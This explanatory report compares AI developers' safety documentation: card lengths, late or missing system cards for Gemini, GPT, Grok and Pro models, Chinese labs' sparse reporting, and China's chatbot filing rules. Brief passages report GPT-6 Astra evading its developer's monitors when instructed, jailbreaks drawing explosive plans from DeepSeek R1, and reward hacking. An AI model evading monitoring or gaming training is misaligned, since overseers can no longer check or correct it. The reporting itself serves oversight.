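In a July 2026 comparison of three documents, Anthropic's document for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long, about twelve times the length of Google's 26-page document for Gemini 3. The document for GPT-5.6 was 77 pages long.

The largest count is 319 pages, listed for the system card PDF on Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives the same count. The figures for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 have no such confirmation, so they are better treated as approximate.

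Later documents make the gap look less like a fixed difference between companies. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on severe risks begins on page 71. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon runs past page 92, more than three times the figure quoted for Gemini 3. Google's testing may well have improved between the two models, but surely not by that much, so the company seems to have changed how much it puts in one file. The page count for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, depends on whether you include the Gemini 3 Pro report that its card refers to.

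Page counts are also an inconsistent measure of length, because a chart can fill a page with hardly any text. Word counts avoid this problem. Free Systems puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, slightly below the average of 30,700 that Campsie and colleagues found for system cards.

Much of a long card may have little to do with severe risk or may repeat an earlier card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes ordinary capability tests such as Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business. The LessWrong review skipped sections that had barely changed since the cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, did much the same with OpenAI's card, remarking that much of the material has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect. This repetition is defensible, because a reader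 who opens only the newest card still needs complete information, but it means page counts overstate how much a reader learns about the new model.

Change logs make a document slightly longer but much easier to trust. Anthropic added one to the Fable 5 card two days after publication, listing corrections to figures, a benchmark description and an outside group's credit. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also has a change log.

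A short document can give the main findings, including unwelcome ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes seven points in fewer than a thousand words. It discloses that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Those few paragraphs are more useful for deciding whether to worry about Astra than a hundred pages of capability scores would be. Readers who want to check the findings still need the full card, because the overview has almost no methods and few numbers.

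Counting pages on a single risk is a little more informative. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the card covers biological capabilities on pages 7 to 22, a total of 16 pages. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report devotes about 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, and about 15 to harmful manipulation. This probably doesn't mean Google considers manipulation a graver danger than weapons of mass destruction, since some tests take more room to describe.

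A better guide to a document's quality is what outsiders can do with it. Mowshowitz found enough in the Mythos 5.2 card to agree with Anthropic's decision on biological risk, to agree tentatively that misalignment risk was low, and to dispute its conclusion about the model's autonomy. But he also wanted to know how high the biology results would have had to be to cross the next threshold. A sentence giving that number would have made the card more useful, and extra test results can't replace it.

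## Missing, late and partial documents at American developers

Six American releases between March 2025 and July 2026 drew criticism for missing, late or incomplete safety documentation. Some documents arrived days, weeks or months after launch. In other cases the company argued that the model needed no card, or that tests of a related model were sufficient.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card with it. On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google still hadn't published one a week later. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or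 American government's AI safety institute had tested the model. Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

Critics accused Google of breaking promises to governments, and they also objected more broadly to the speed of AI releases. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, argued that companies unable to meet basic transparency commitments must be releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said nobody would accept a car or a plane that its maker rushed to market and checked for safety later. Her comparison fits an untested model better than one with a late report, and Google said it had done the tests. But if Google finished the tests before launch, it is unclear why publishing the results took weeks. Internal approval may have been slow, or the testing may have been less complete than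 Google implied.

Google published a report in mid-April, about three weeks after launch, but critics found it had too little detail to judge the model's risks. In a model card updated on May 9, Google DeepMind relabelled the March version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and said the full technical report would follow once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. Google therefore seems to have timed its fullest documentation by the product's formal status, not by when people could first use the model. Fuller results were out by November, when the Future of Life Institute listed them in four risk areas.

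OpenAI, like Google, was late with a card that year. Nolan and Kahn note that it published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for writing long research reports, weeks after the product launched.

### GPT-4.1

In mid-April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. This family of models did better than some competitors at programming. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model". That same week, OpenAI described a new monitor for its latest reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that detects prompts about chemical and biological threats and instructs the models to withhold harmful advice. OpenAI was evidently concentrating its safety work on the models it considered most capable.

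This is a reasonable way to set priorities. If a company has already tested and released a stronger model, a weaker one probably won't give an attacker much they couldn't already get. The voluntary pledge OpenAI and others made at the White House in 2023 also applied only to models more powerful than the existing state of the art, so GPT-4.1 arguably fell outside it.

The reasoning has two problems, though. First, a model can be weaker overall and still be better at something that affects risk, such as writing code. Second, a model's danger depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities. A slightly weaker model that rarely refuses harmful requests could be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses them. Someone choosing a model for a product would want to know about both its abilities and its safeguards.

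Because there was no agreed definition of a frontier model, outsiders also had to accept OpenAI's decision about whether GPT-4.1 was one. A system card would have contained some of the evidence for that decision.

OpenAI now publishes some safety documentation for many models that are not its most capable. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and October 2026 updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A short addendum would have been a sensible option for GPT-4.1, since it takes much less work than a new card and at least lets readers see which results still apply.

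### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and did not respond when Fortune asked whether one existed or was coming. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasts this with Google and OpenAI, which had published some cards late but had provided at least some safety information for most of their strongest models.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, came closest to explaining the lack of reporting. He said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He asked which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Neither man is neutral, since Marks works for a competitor and Hendrycks advises xAI. But Marks's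 questions were fair, and Hendrycks's statement that xAI had run tests doesn't answer any of them.

Meanwhile, users were finding problems on their own. When asked for its opinion on political subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views first. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a meme in which an earlier version of Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI publicly explained both problems, changed the model's standing instructions and published the new ones.

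These incidents are only weak evidence about what the missing card would have contained. Tests for biological or cyber risk would not have caught either problem, though ordinary tests of the model's behaviour might have. But the incidents show that xAI could explain a fault in some detail within days when it chose to, so lack of time is a less plausible reason for its silence about the dangerous-capability tests.

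xAI did publish results later. By November 2025 the Future of Life Institute could list them for three risk areas, so the delay was at most about four months.

### OpenAI's Pro versions

OpenAI has released several "Pro" versions of its reasoning models without their own system cards. These versions are slower and more expensive, and are meant for people who want the best possible answers. OpenAI says a Pro version is the same underlying model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", which means the system works through a problem several times at once and uses those attempts to produce one answer.

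The practice goes back at least to o3-pro, in June 2025, when OpenAI referred readers to the existing o3 card because the two products used the same model. In the GPT-5 system card that August, OpenAI said it had not repeated the safety evaluations for the Pro version because its results for the ordinary reasoning version were "strong proxies." GPT-5.2 Pro followed on December 11, 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026. The card published with GPT-5.4 covered only the ordinary version, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

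#### Whether the base model is a good proxy

The argument for relying on the base model's safety assessment has some merit. The Pro version has the same trained parameters, so its behavior, such as which requests it refuses, will probably be similar. Customers can also imitate the Pro setting fairly well by putting the same question to the base model many times and asking another model to pick the best answer. If doing this made the base model dangerous, OpenAI shouldn't have released the base model either. A good enough safety assessment of the base model should therefore cover anything that people can build around it, including OpenAI's own Pro setting.

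But this works only if OpenAI tests the base model with as much effort as the Pro version uses. A model that fails a hard task in one attempt may succeed when it gets many attempts and a way to choose among them. If the tests allow only one attempt, the results will understate what the Pro version can do.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected to the missing o3-pro card. He wrote that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". Customers buy a system, so the card should describe that system. Brundage accepted that OpenAI might have had a decent reason to skip a full assessment, for instance because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, but thought it should have given that reason openly. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's test scores on the charts, because OpenAI's safety framework relies heavily on such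 scores and o3-pro's were presumably different.

About two months later, OpenAI explained its reasoning in the GPT-5 card, as Brundage had requested. It also made an exception by running the biology evaluations on GPT-5 Pro as well, because the ordinary reasoning version of GPT-5 was close to the "High" threshold for biological risk and OpenAI acknowledged that parallel computing could raise scores further. This was sensible, but in doing so OpenAI conceded part of the critics' point. A proxy is least reliable when the base model is just below a threshold, and readers can't tell how close it is unless the developer publishes the scores.

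The missing GPT-5.4 Pro results are somewhat less worrying for the same reason. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, and applied the corresponding safeguards. Tests of the Pro version could have changed its category only if they showed it had reached Critical, a much higher bar.

#### What separate tests have found

In early 2026, two outside researchers meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, on GPT-5.2 Thinking, but ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake and spent $6,000. Pro did noticeably better than Thinking. On questions about scientific figures, it performed about as well without tools as Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.6 did with them. When the researchers looked for OpenAI's own numbers to compare, they found no safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro.

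The pair first presented this as a new problem with an untested model. They later added that the practice dated back to o3-pro, that others had already complained about it, and that the Pro versions were probably not separate models. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mostly because OpenAI's filters would apply to it anyway. They were still concerned that if developers publish results only for the second-best version of a system, researchers and policymakers will think dangerous capabilities are further away than they are.

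OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) provided better evidence. It kept the company's general policy on proxies, but said OpenAI would test the Pro version separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro 39.26%. The Pro version's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was about six times the ordinary version's, but both gains were far below the 30-point jump that OpenAI had set in advance as the threshold for further investigation.

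The results were closer to the expert baseline on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn in a laboratory and that rarely appears in papers. The baseline was 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below that when OpenAI excluded the questions the model refused, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI reported the Pro score in a sentence under a chart that omitted that model.

These results suggest that the base model is a reasonable proxy for some purposes and a poor one for others. On biochemistry, the Pro setting made a bigger difference than the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI considered worth a full system card. But neither result changed a decision, since OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High for biology. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly found the use of proxies fine in most cases and suspicious in a few.

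OpenAI has also started to describe how much computing power and reasoning effort it uses when testing the base model. To rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, it tested whether GPT-5.5 could find and exploit flaws in well-protected software when given large amounts of computing power. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to find the limit of what a model can do. It runs tests of unsafe answers at the lowest effort setting available to users, because that covers most real use. This partly answers the criticism but doesn't settle the matter for Pro, because a model might gain more or less from several parallel attempts than from longer reasoning.

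### Gemini 3.5

A July 2026 post reported that Google had published no long safety report for Gemini 3.5. The newsletter Handy AI went further in *Model Drop*, shortly after Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May, writing that Google had published no safety card for the model, given no "Preparedness Framework" classifications and set no date for doing so.

The newsletter's claim does not match what is now public. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), a seven-page PDF also available as a web page, is marked "Published: May 2026". The card gives no day, so it is unclear whether Handy AI overlooked it or wrote before Google posted it. The complaint about classifications was also misplaced, since the Preparedness Framework belongs to OpenAI. Google's equivalent, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without extra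 safeguards.

The July post was right that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no long report. For the November 2025 launch of Gemini 3 Pro, Google had published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separately from the model card. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. The Gemini 3.5 Flash model card covers all of this in three short paragraphs.

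Much of that card refers readers to other cards, including the Gemini 3 Flash card for training data, known limitations, acceptable uses and safety policies. Google gives a few new results for ordinary content safety, but only as changes from Gemini 3 Flash. It reports that the new model did 3.9% better on text safety, for example, but not how often either model gave an unsafe answer.

The web version of Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) relies on an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro for severe risks. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as its most generally capable model at the time and says it reached none of the critical levels. Google found that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to these risks, and concluded that it was unlikely to reach those levels either. Google ran extra cybersecurity tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed an early-warning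 threshold in that area. It reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed below the critical level, but gave no scores.

Google's argument is stronger than the one OpenAI makes for its Pro versions. Google applies results from a stronger model to a weaker one, which should work if the ranking is correct, while OpenAI applies results from an ordinary setting to a more powerful one, where they might not hold. The difference is even clearer in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, which relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. Deep Think uses extra computing power on hard problems, much as OpenAI's Pro setting does, so Google had tested the most powerful configuration first.

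The weak point is the assumption that Gemini 3.5 Flash was the less capable model. It scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ten of the 13 rows in Google's benchmark table that have scores for both models. It led by 76.2% to 70.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and by 57.9% to 43.0% on a test of financial analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on a broad exam of expert knowledge, on abstract puzzles and on one of two tests of long documents. The newer model therefore seems to have been better at carrying out tasks but worse at answering the hardest questions.

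Google's conclusion may still be correct. Expert knowledge probably matters more for biological weapons, where Gemini 3.1 Pro looks stronger. Skill at carrying out tasks matters more for cyberattacks, the one area where Google tested Gemini 3.5 Flash separately. But skill at long tasks is also relevant to automated AI research, for which Google published only its overall judgement. One more page with the cybersecurity scores and a direct comparison of the two models would have let readers check that judgement.

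Google kept using this approach for the rest of the series. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card also refers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro evaluation. By August 26, however, Google DeepMind (2026) reported in an updated card for its audio models that it had evaluated both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash for severe risks. It described the two as its most generally capable models, so it was evidently no longer treating Flash models as automatically weaker.

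### Grok 4.5

xAI, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026. The model was available immediately through the company's developer console, its coding tool and the code editor Cursor, but not yet in the European Union, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5*. The day after launch, Handy AI, in a *Model Drop* post on Grok 4.5, pointed out that there was no model card, although the company had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. Osmani, a software developer who thought the new model was a real improvement, urged SpaceXAI a few days later to publish its safeguards so that people could adopt it without reservations.

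SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14, six days after the model's launch. In the card, SpaceXAI gives no reason for the delay. Quartz (2026) had reported that the company was aiming for a European launch in mid-July, so it may have prepared the card for that launch, but this is only a guess from the dates. The delay could also raise a legal question under SB 53.

The card is detailed despite its timing. SpaceXAI reported six scores for biology and chemistry, two cybersecurity tests, and results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also covered child safety, self-harm, political bias and dishonesty. Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the harmful requests in the jailbreak tests and 7.8% of those in an internal hacking test. The company also used 29 tasks from its engineers' work to measure how well the model could help train its successors.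 This was an improvement on Grok 4.1, for which the Future of Life Institute had found nothing on automated AI research.

#### How the card changed in six days

SpaceXAI revised its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) on July 20 and put the revision date on the cover, but did not list the changes. The July 20 edition reports the same safety test scores as the July 14 card but changes several of the details needed to interpret them.

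| Item | July 14 | July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 pages | 28 pages |
| Grok 4.5 on WMDP, biology and chemistry | 90.9% and 87.3% | 90.9% and 87.3% |
| Conditions for the WMDP test | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on CyberGym | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| Grok 4.5's rank on CyberGym | First of three | Third of six |
| Grok 4.5 on DeepSearchQA | 85.3% | 38.4% |
| Physical engineering tests | None | Three |

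The most important change concerns WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. On July 14, SpaceXAI said it had run the test with the released model's safeguards on. On July 20, it said it had run its biology and chemistry tests without safeguards unless otherwise stated, but the scores were identical. The score is a better measure of the model's knowledge if the safeguards were off, because they could have blocked some answers and lowered it. The later description is probably a correction, since developers usually turn safeguards off to measure capability, but readers have to infer this.

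The CyberGym correction made Grok 4.5 look less exceptional. In the July 14 version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero because, as a footnote explained, it had refused every task. SpaceXAI had tested its own model with safeguards off. In the revision, SpaceXAI replaced the zero with the 78.1% from Anthropic's own card and added three more models, two of which scored higher than Grok 4.5. The new comparison is much fairer, but the revision has no list of changes, so someone who downloaded the card in its first week would not know that its chart was misleading.

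SpaceXAI seems to have introduced at least one new error. The July 20 scores for DeepSearchQA, which tests how well models answer questions by searching, are 38.4% for Grok 4.5 and 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These are exactly the scores the two models received on RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases, so someone probably copied the wrong chart. The error has no bearing on safety, but it suggests that the company was still assembling the card in a hurry.

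In the revision, SpaceXAI also removed a paragraph on how its filters should block dangerous biology requests even when the model is using analysis tools. It kept the 7.8% figure for the hacking test but relabelled it as covering both clearly harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, which have legitimate and harmful uses.

#### What is missing from both versions

SpaceXAI concluded that Grok 4.5 has "solid but sub-threshold" knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry, but did not give the threshold or explain why it chose it. It also left out human scores for comparison. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gives the median expert score on a similar set of virology questions as 22.1%. Grok 4.5 may therefore have done about three times as well as a typical expert on this kind of question and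 still counted as below the threshold. There may be good reasons for that, since answering questions is much easier than making a weapon.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test of spotting mistakes in laboratory instructions, while GPT-5.5 scored below 54% on OpenAI's open-ended version. Grok 4.5 is very unlikely to have been that far ahead in biology, so the two companies must have set or graded the questions differently.

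Neither version describes safety testing by an outside organisation. Outside groups ran some of the coding and office benchmarks, but not the tests for biological, chemical or cyber risk. OpenAI, by contrast, reported biology tests of GPT-5.5 by the nonprofit SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SpaceXAI also reported no human uplift trial, and no test of whether the model would sabotage its developer's work or evade monitoring. Its honesty tests are relevant to sabotage and evasion, but they measure only whether the model lies under pressure or claims work it hasn't done.

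These omissions fit SpaceXAI's stated purpose for the card, which is mainly to show where the model is most useful. Mitchell and colleagues had a similar purpose in mind for model cards in 2018, but it is not enough for a reader who wants to know whether the company should have released the model.

### Patterns across the six cases

None of these cases shows that a developer released a model without testing it. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, an adviser said xAI had tested Grok 4, and both companies later published results. The disputes are mostly about when outsiders could see the evidence and whether it applied to the product on sale. This is less alarming than releasing untested models, but outsiders could not tell whether the models had been tested when they came out.

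When companies defended a missing or thin document, they did so by comparing the new model with others. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was below the frontier and that GPT-5 Pro was close enough to GPT-5. Google said Gemini 3.5 Flash was no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each claim was plausible, but the company had published few or none of the test results needed to check it. A short addendum with the relevant scores would usually have been enough, so the effort of writing a full system card is a weak excuse.

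All six models run on the companies' own servers, so the developers could still fix problems found after launch, as xAI did when it rewrote Grok 4's instructions.

Criticism may have helped get some documents published. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about a week after Fortune's article, and SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.5 card within a week of the first complaints. But Google had promised its report before the article came out, and SpaceXAI may have planned its card all along, so the timing is weak evidence that criticism made a difference.

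The cases also can't show how often American developers release models without safety documentation, or whether the problem is getting better or worse. People wrote about them because something seemed to be missing from a well-known company's product. Cards published on time rarely make the news, nor do missing cards for little-known models. Reports of missing documents can also be mistaken, as the Gemini 3.5 Flash claim was. None of the six cases involves Anthropic, Amazon or Meta, but that could reflect better documentation, less scrutiny or which cases attracted attention.

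## What Chinese developers publish and what they file with the state

Chinese developers seldom write system cards, whereas disputes over American models are mostly about system cards that came late or covered a different version. With a major model, Chinese developers usually publish the weights and a technical report on how they built the model and how well it performs. They also send safety documents to the government, which keeps them private. Outsiders therefore have to work out from a thin public record how much testing the developers did.

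SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases from nine companies, according to China Economic Review. Five of the companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, make many of China's best-known open-weight models. The other four are ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun.

### What comes with a major model

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, found that most Chinese labs publish their source code and weights. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site. Someone who adapts a Qwen model rarely has the resources to repeat the safety tests, so a gap in Alibaba's documentation probably carries over to many of these versions.

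The table covers eight major releases. The last column shows only what the developer itself reported about safety.

| Developer and model | Release | Documents and licence | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Paper; MIT licence | None at release, general safety tests eight months later |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | April 2025 | Technical report; Apache 2.0 licence | None |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | Technical report; Apache 2.0 licence | None |
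| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Technical report; modified MIT licence | Responses to harmful requests and jailbreaks |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Technical report; MIT licence | Multiple-choice test on seven general topics |
| Zhipu GLM-5 | February 2026 | Technical report; MIT licence | Mention of safety evaluations without details, one hacking score |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Technical report and model card; MIT licence | None |
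| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Launch post | One hacking score, with and without safety measures |

The MIT and Apache licences allow almost any use, so a developer that chooses one gives up most of its legal control over how people use the weights.

Two of the 2025 reports have a real section on safety. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes using an automated tool to attack the model with prompts about harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security, and compares the results with those for DeepSeek and Qwen models. Some prompts concerned chemical and biological weapons. But this kind of test only measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure how much the model's answers would help someone who got past the refusals.

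Zhipu tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as ethics, mental health, privacy and bias. A high score on these questions does not rule out extensive knowledge of pathogens.

Alibaba published a technical report on Qwen3Guard, a set of models that detect unsafe prompts and answers. These filters could make a product built on Qwen3 safer, but a report on them can't replace tests of Qwen3 itself. Less is documented about MiniMax than about the other four companies, partly because neither the Stanford index nor the AI Safety Index covers it.

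With open-weight models, it can also be unclear whether documentation is due when users first get access or when the weights are released. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that Moonshot's 47-page technical report came out with the weights, so users had the model for up to 11 days before they had the report. For most purposes the weights release is the more important deadline, because until then Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn the model.

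### DeepSeek, from R1 to V4

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, on January 20, 2025. In the accompanying paper, the company described a final round of training to make the model helpful and harmless, but reported no safety tests that would show whether the training had made it safer. The company did report that R1 scored lower than its older V3 model on a Chinese quiz of factual knowledge, mainly because safety training had taught R1 to refuse some questions. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training.

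The journal Nature published a revised version of the paper on September 17, nearly eight months later, this time with a safety report in the supplementary material. DeepSeek had run public safety benchmarks and its own tests, tried the model in 50 languages, and attacked it with jailbreaks. It concluded that R1 on its own was moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and considerably safer with the company's "risk control system", which screens conversations.

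R1 is an open-weight model, so people can run it without the screening that DeepSeek applies to its own chatbot. Anyone who downloads it has to add their own screening. DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning could make such plans more workable. It also warned that further training could weaken the model's built-in protections.

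Like Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2, the safety report mainly covered whether the model would give harmful answers. It included no test of how much R1 could help a person carry out an attack, and it came out long after anyone could download the weights. SemiAnalysis found that this order is usual in China, where 22 of the 31 releases with a matched safety result got that result only after launch.

Peer review probably explains some of the improvement. Nature's news staff reported that DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments. If so, DeepSeek was able to produce a safety report when reviewers who could reject its paper asked for one.

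DeepSeek released the V4 series on April 24, 2026, in a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 285 billion. Its model card (DeepSeek, 2026) has eight pages, several of them nearly empty. The card covers the architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but not safety results, known limits or safeguards. For acceptable uses, DeepSeek refers its online customers to its terms of service and people who download the weights to the MIT licence, which doesn't prohibit any particular use.

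The headings in DeepSeek's card closely match a form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including less obvious ones such as "technical means for model integration" and "required hardware", so DeepSeek probably wrote the card with European rules in mind. That would explain why it says so much about data and licensing and reports no safety tests.

An unsigned review, *DeepSeek V4*, found that the model's longer technical report did not discuss safety, and the Future of Life Institute had found no results from dangerous-capability tests of V4 by June. DeepSeek released an updated V4-Pro on August 13. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) cites the original V4 report but no new report for the update.

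DeepSeek's safety reporting has therefore got worse since the Nature paper, while its models have become much more capable. The company still publishes some related research. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. This research is useful, but users can't learn from it how dangerous V4 is.

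### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026, and described it as its most capable open-weight model of about three trillion parameters, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and most of it listed benchmark gains. In one unusual section, Moonshot explained how it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and reduced that ability before releasing the weights.

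According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training text and from the environments where it practised tasks. The company wanted to weaken the model's ability to find and exploit flaws without harming its general programming skills. In a controlled internal test of that ability, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the safety measures.

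The measures reversed only about a sixth of the new model's gain in score. They doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which lowered its score from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier model scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so without the measures the score would have risen by 57.5 points. On this test, at least, the new model is far more useful to a hacker than the old one.

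Removing training data is still a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because Moonshot can't filter requests on other people's computers and users can often train away a model's refusals. Missing skills are harder to restore, because someone has to collect the right material and pay for the training. The 90.5% figure gives a rough idea of what a well-funded group might recover.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that raise the overall limit of cyber capability. This standard is relative, so if another developer released a more dangerous model, Moonshot could filter less and still meet it. The company also argued that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own software.

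Maier noted that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the company released the weights, which it promised to do by November 4. Even with the weights, outsiders can run hacking tests on the finished model but not the unfiltered version, so they can't confirm how much difference the filtering made.

Moonshot may also have had a legal motive for filtering its data. The week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Moonshot must have filtered the data well before then, so the proposal is unlikely to be the reason, but the company may have known that something like it was coming.

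Even with these weaknesses, Moonshot told the public more about one severe risk than DeepSeek did about any risk from V4. Before the weights were out, it gave a score for the model people would download and explained what it had changed. But the section covers only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. SemiAnalysis stopped counting on September 15, so its nine releases with results by launch don't include K3.1 Pro.

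Zhipu has tried a different precaution by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, according to a September report from Concordia AI. A staged release gives a developer some time to notice problems before everyone has the model.

### How a company files a chatbot

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), which took effect on August 15, 2023. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers any general-purpose chatbot open to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the process, which has four main steps.

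1. The company tests its model and writes a security assessment. For this it follows a technical document that TC260, a national standards committee, issued in February 2024. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025.
2. The company sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, together with an application form, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
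3. Provincial officials review the file and try out the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the CAC in Beijing.
4. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list, and the company can open it to everyone.

A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model registers with the provincial office through a simpler process. By the end of 2024, the CAC had approved 302 services, and provincial offices had registered another 105 apps.

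#### What the assessment tests

The 2024 technical document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing (such as stealing trade secrets), violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

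A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test of refusals, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer, some of which are about Chinese politics, history and culture. This second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Companies also check a sample of at least 4,000 items of their training data by hand, and at least 96% of the sample must be acceptable.

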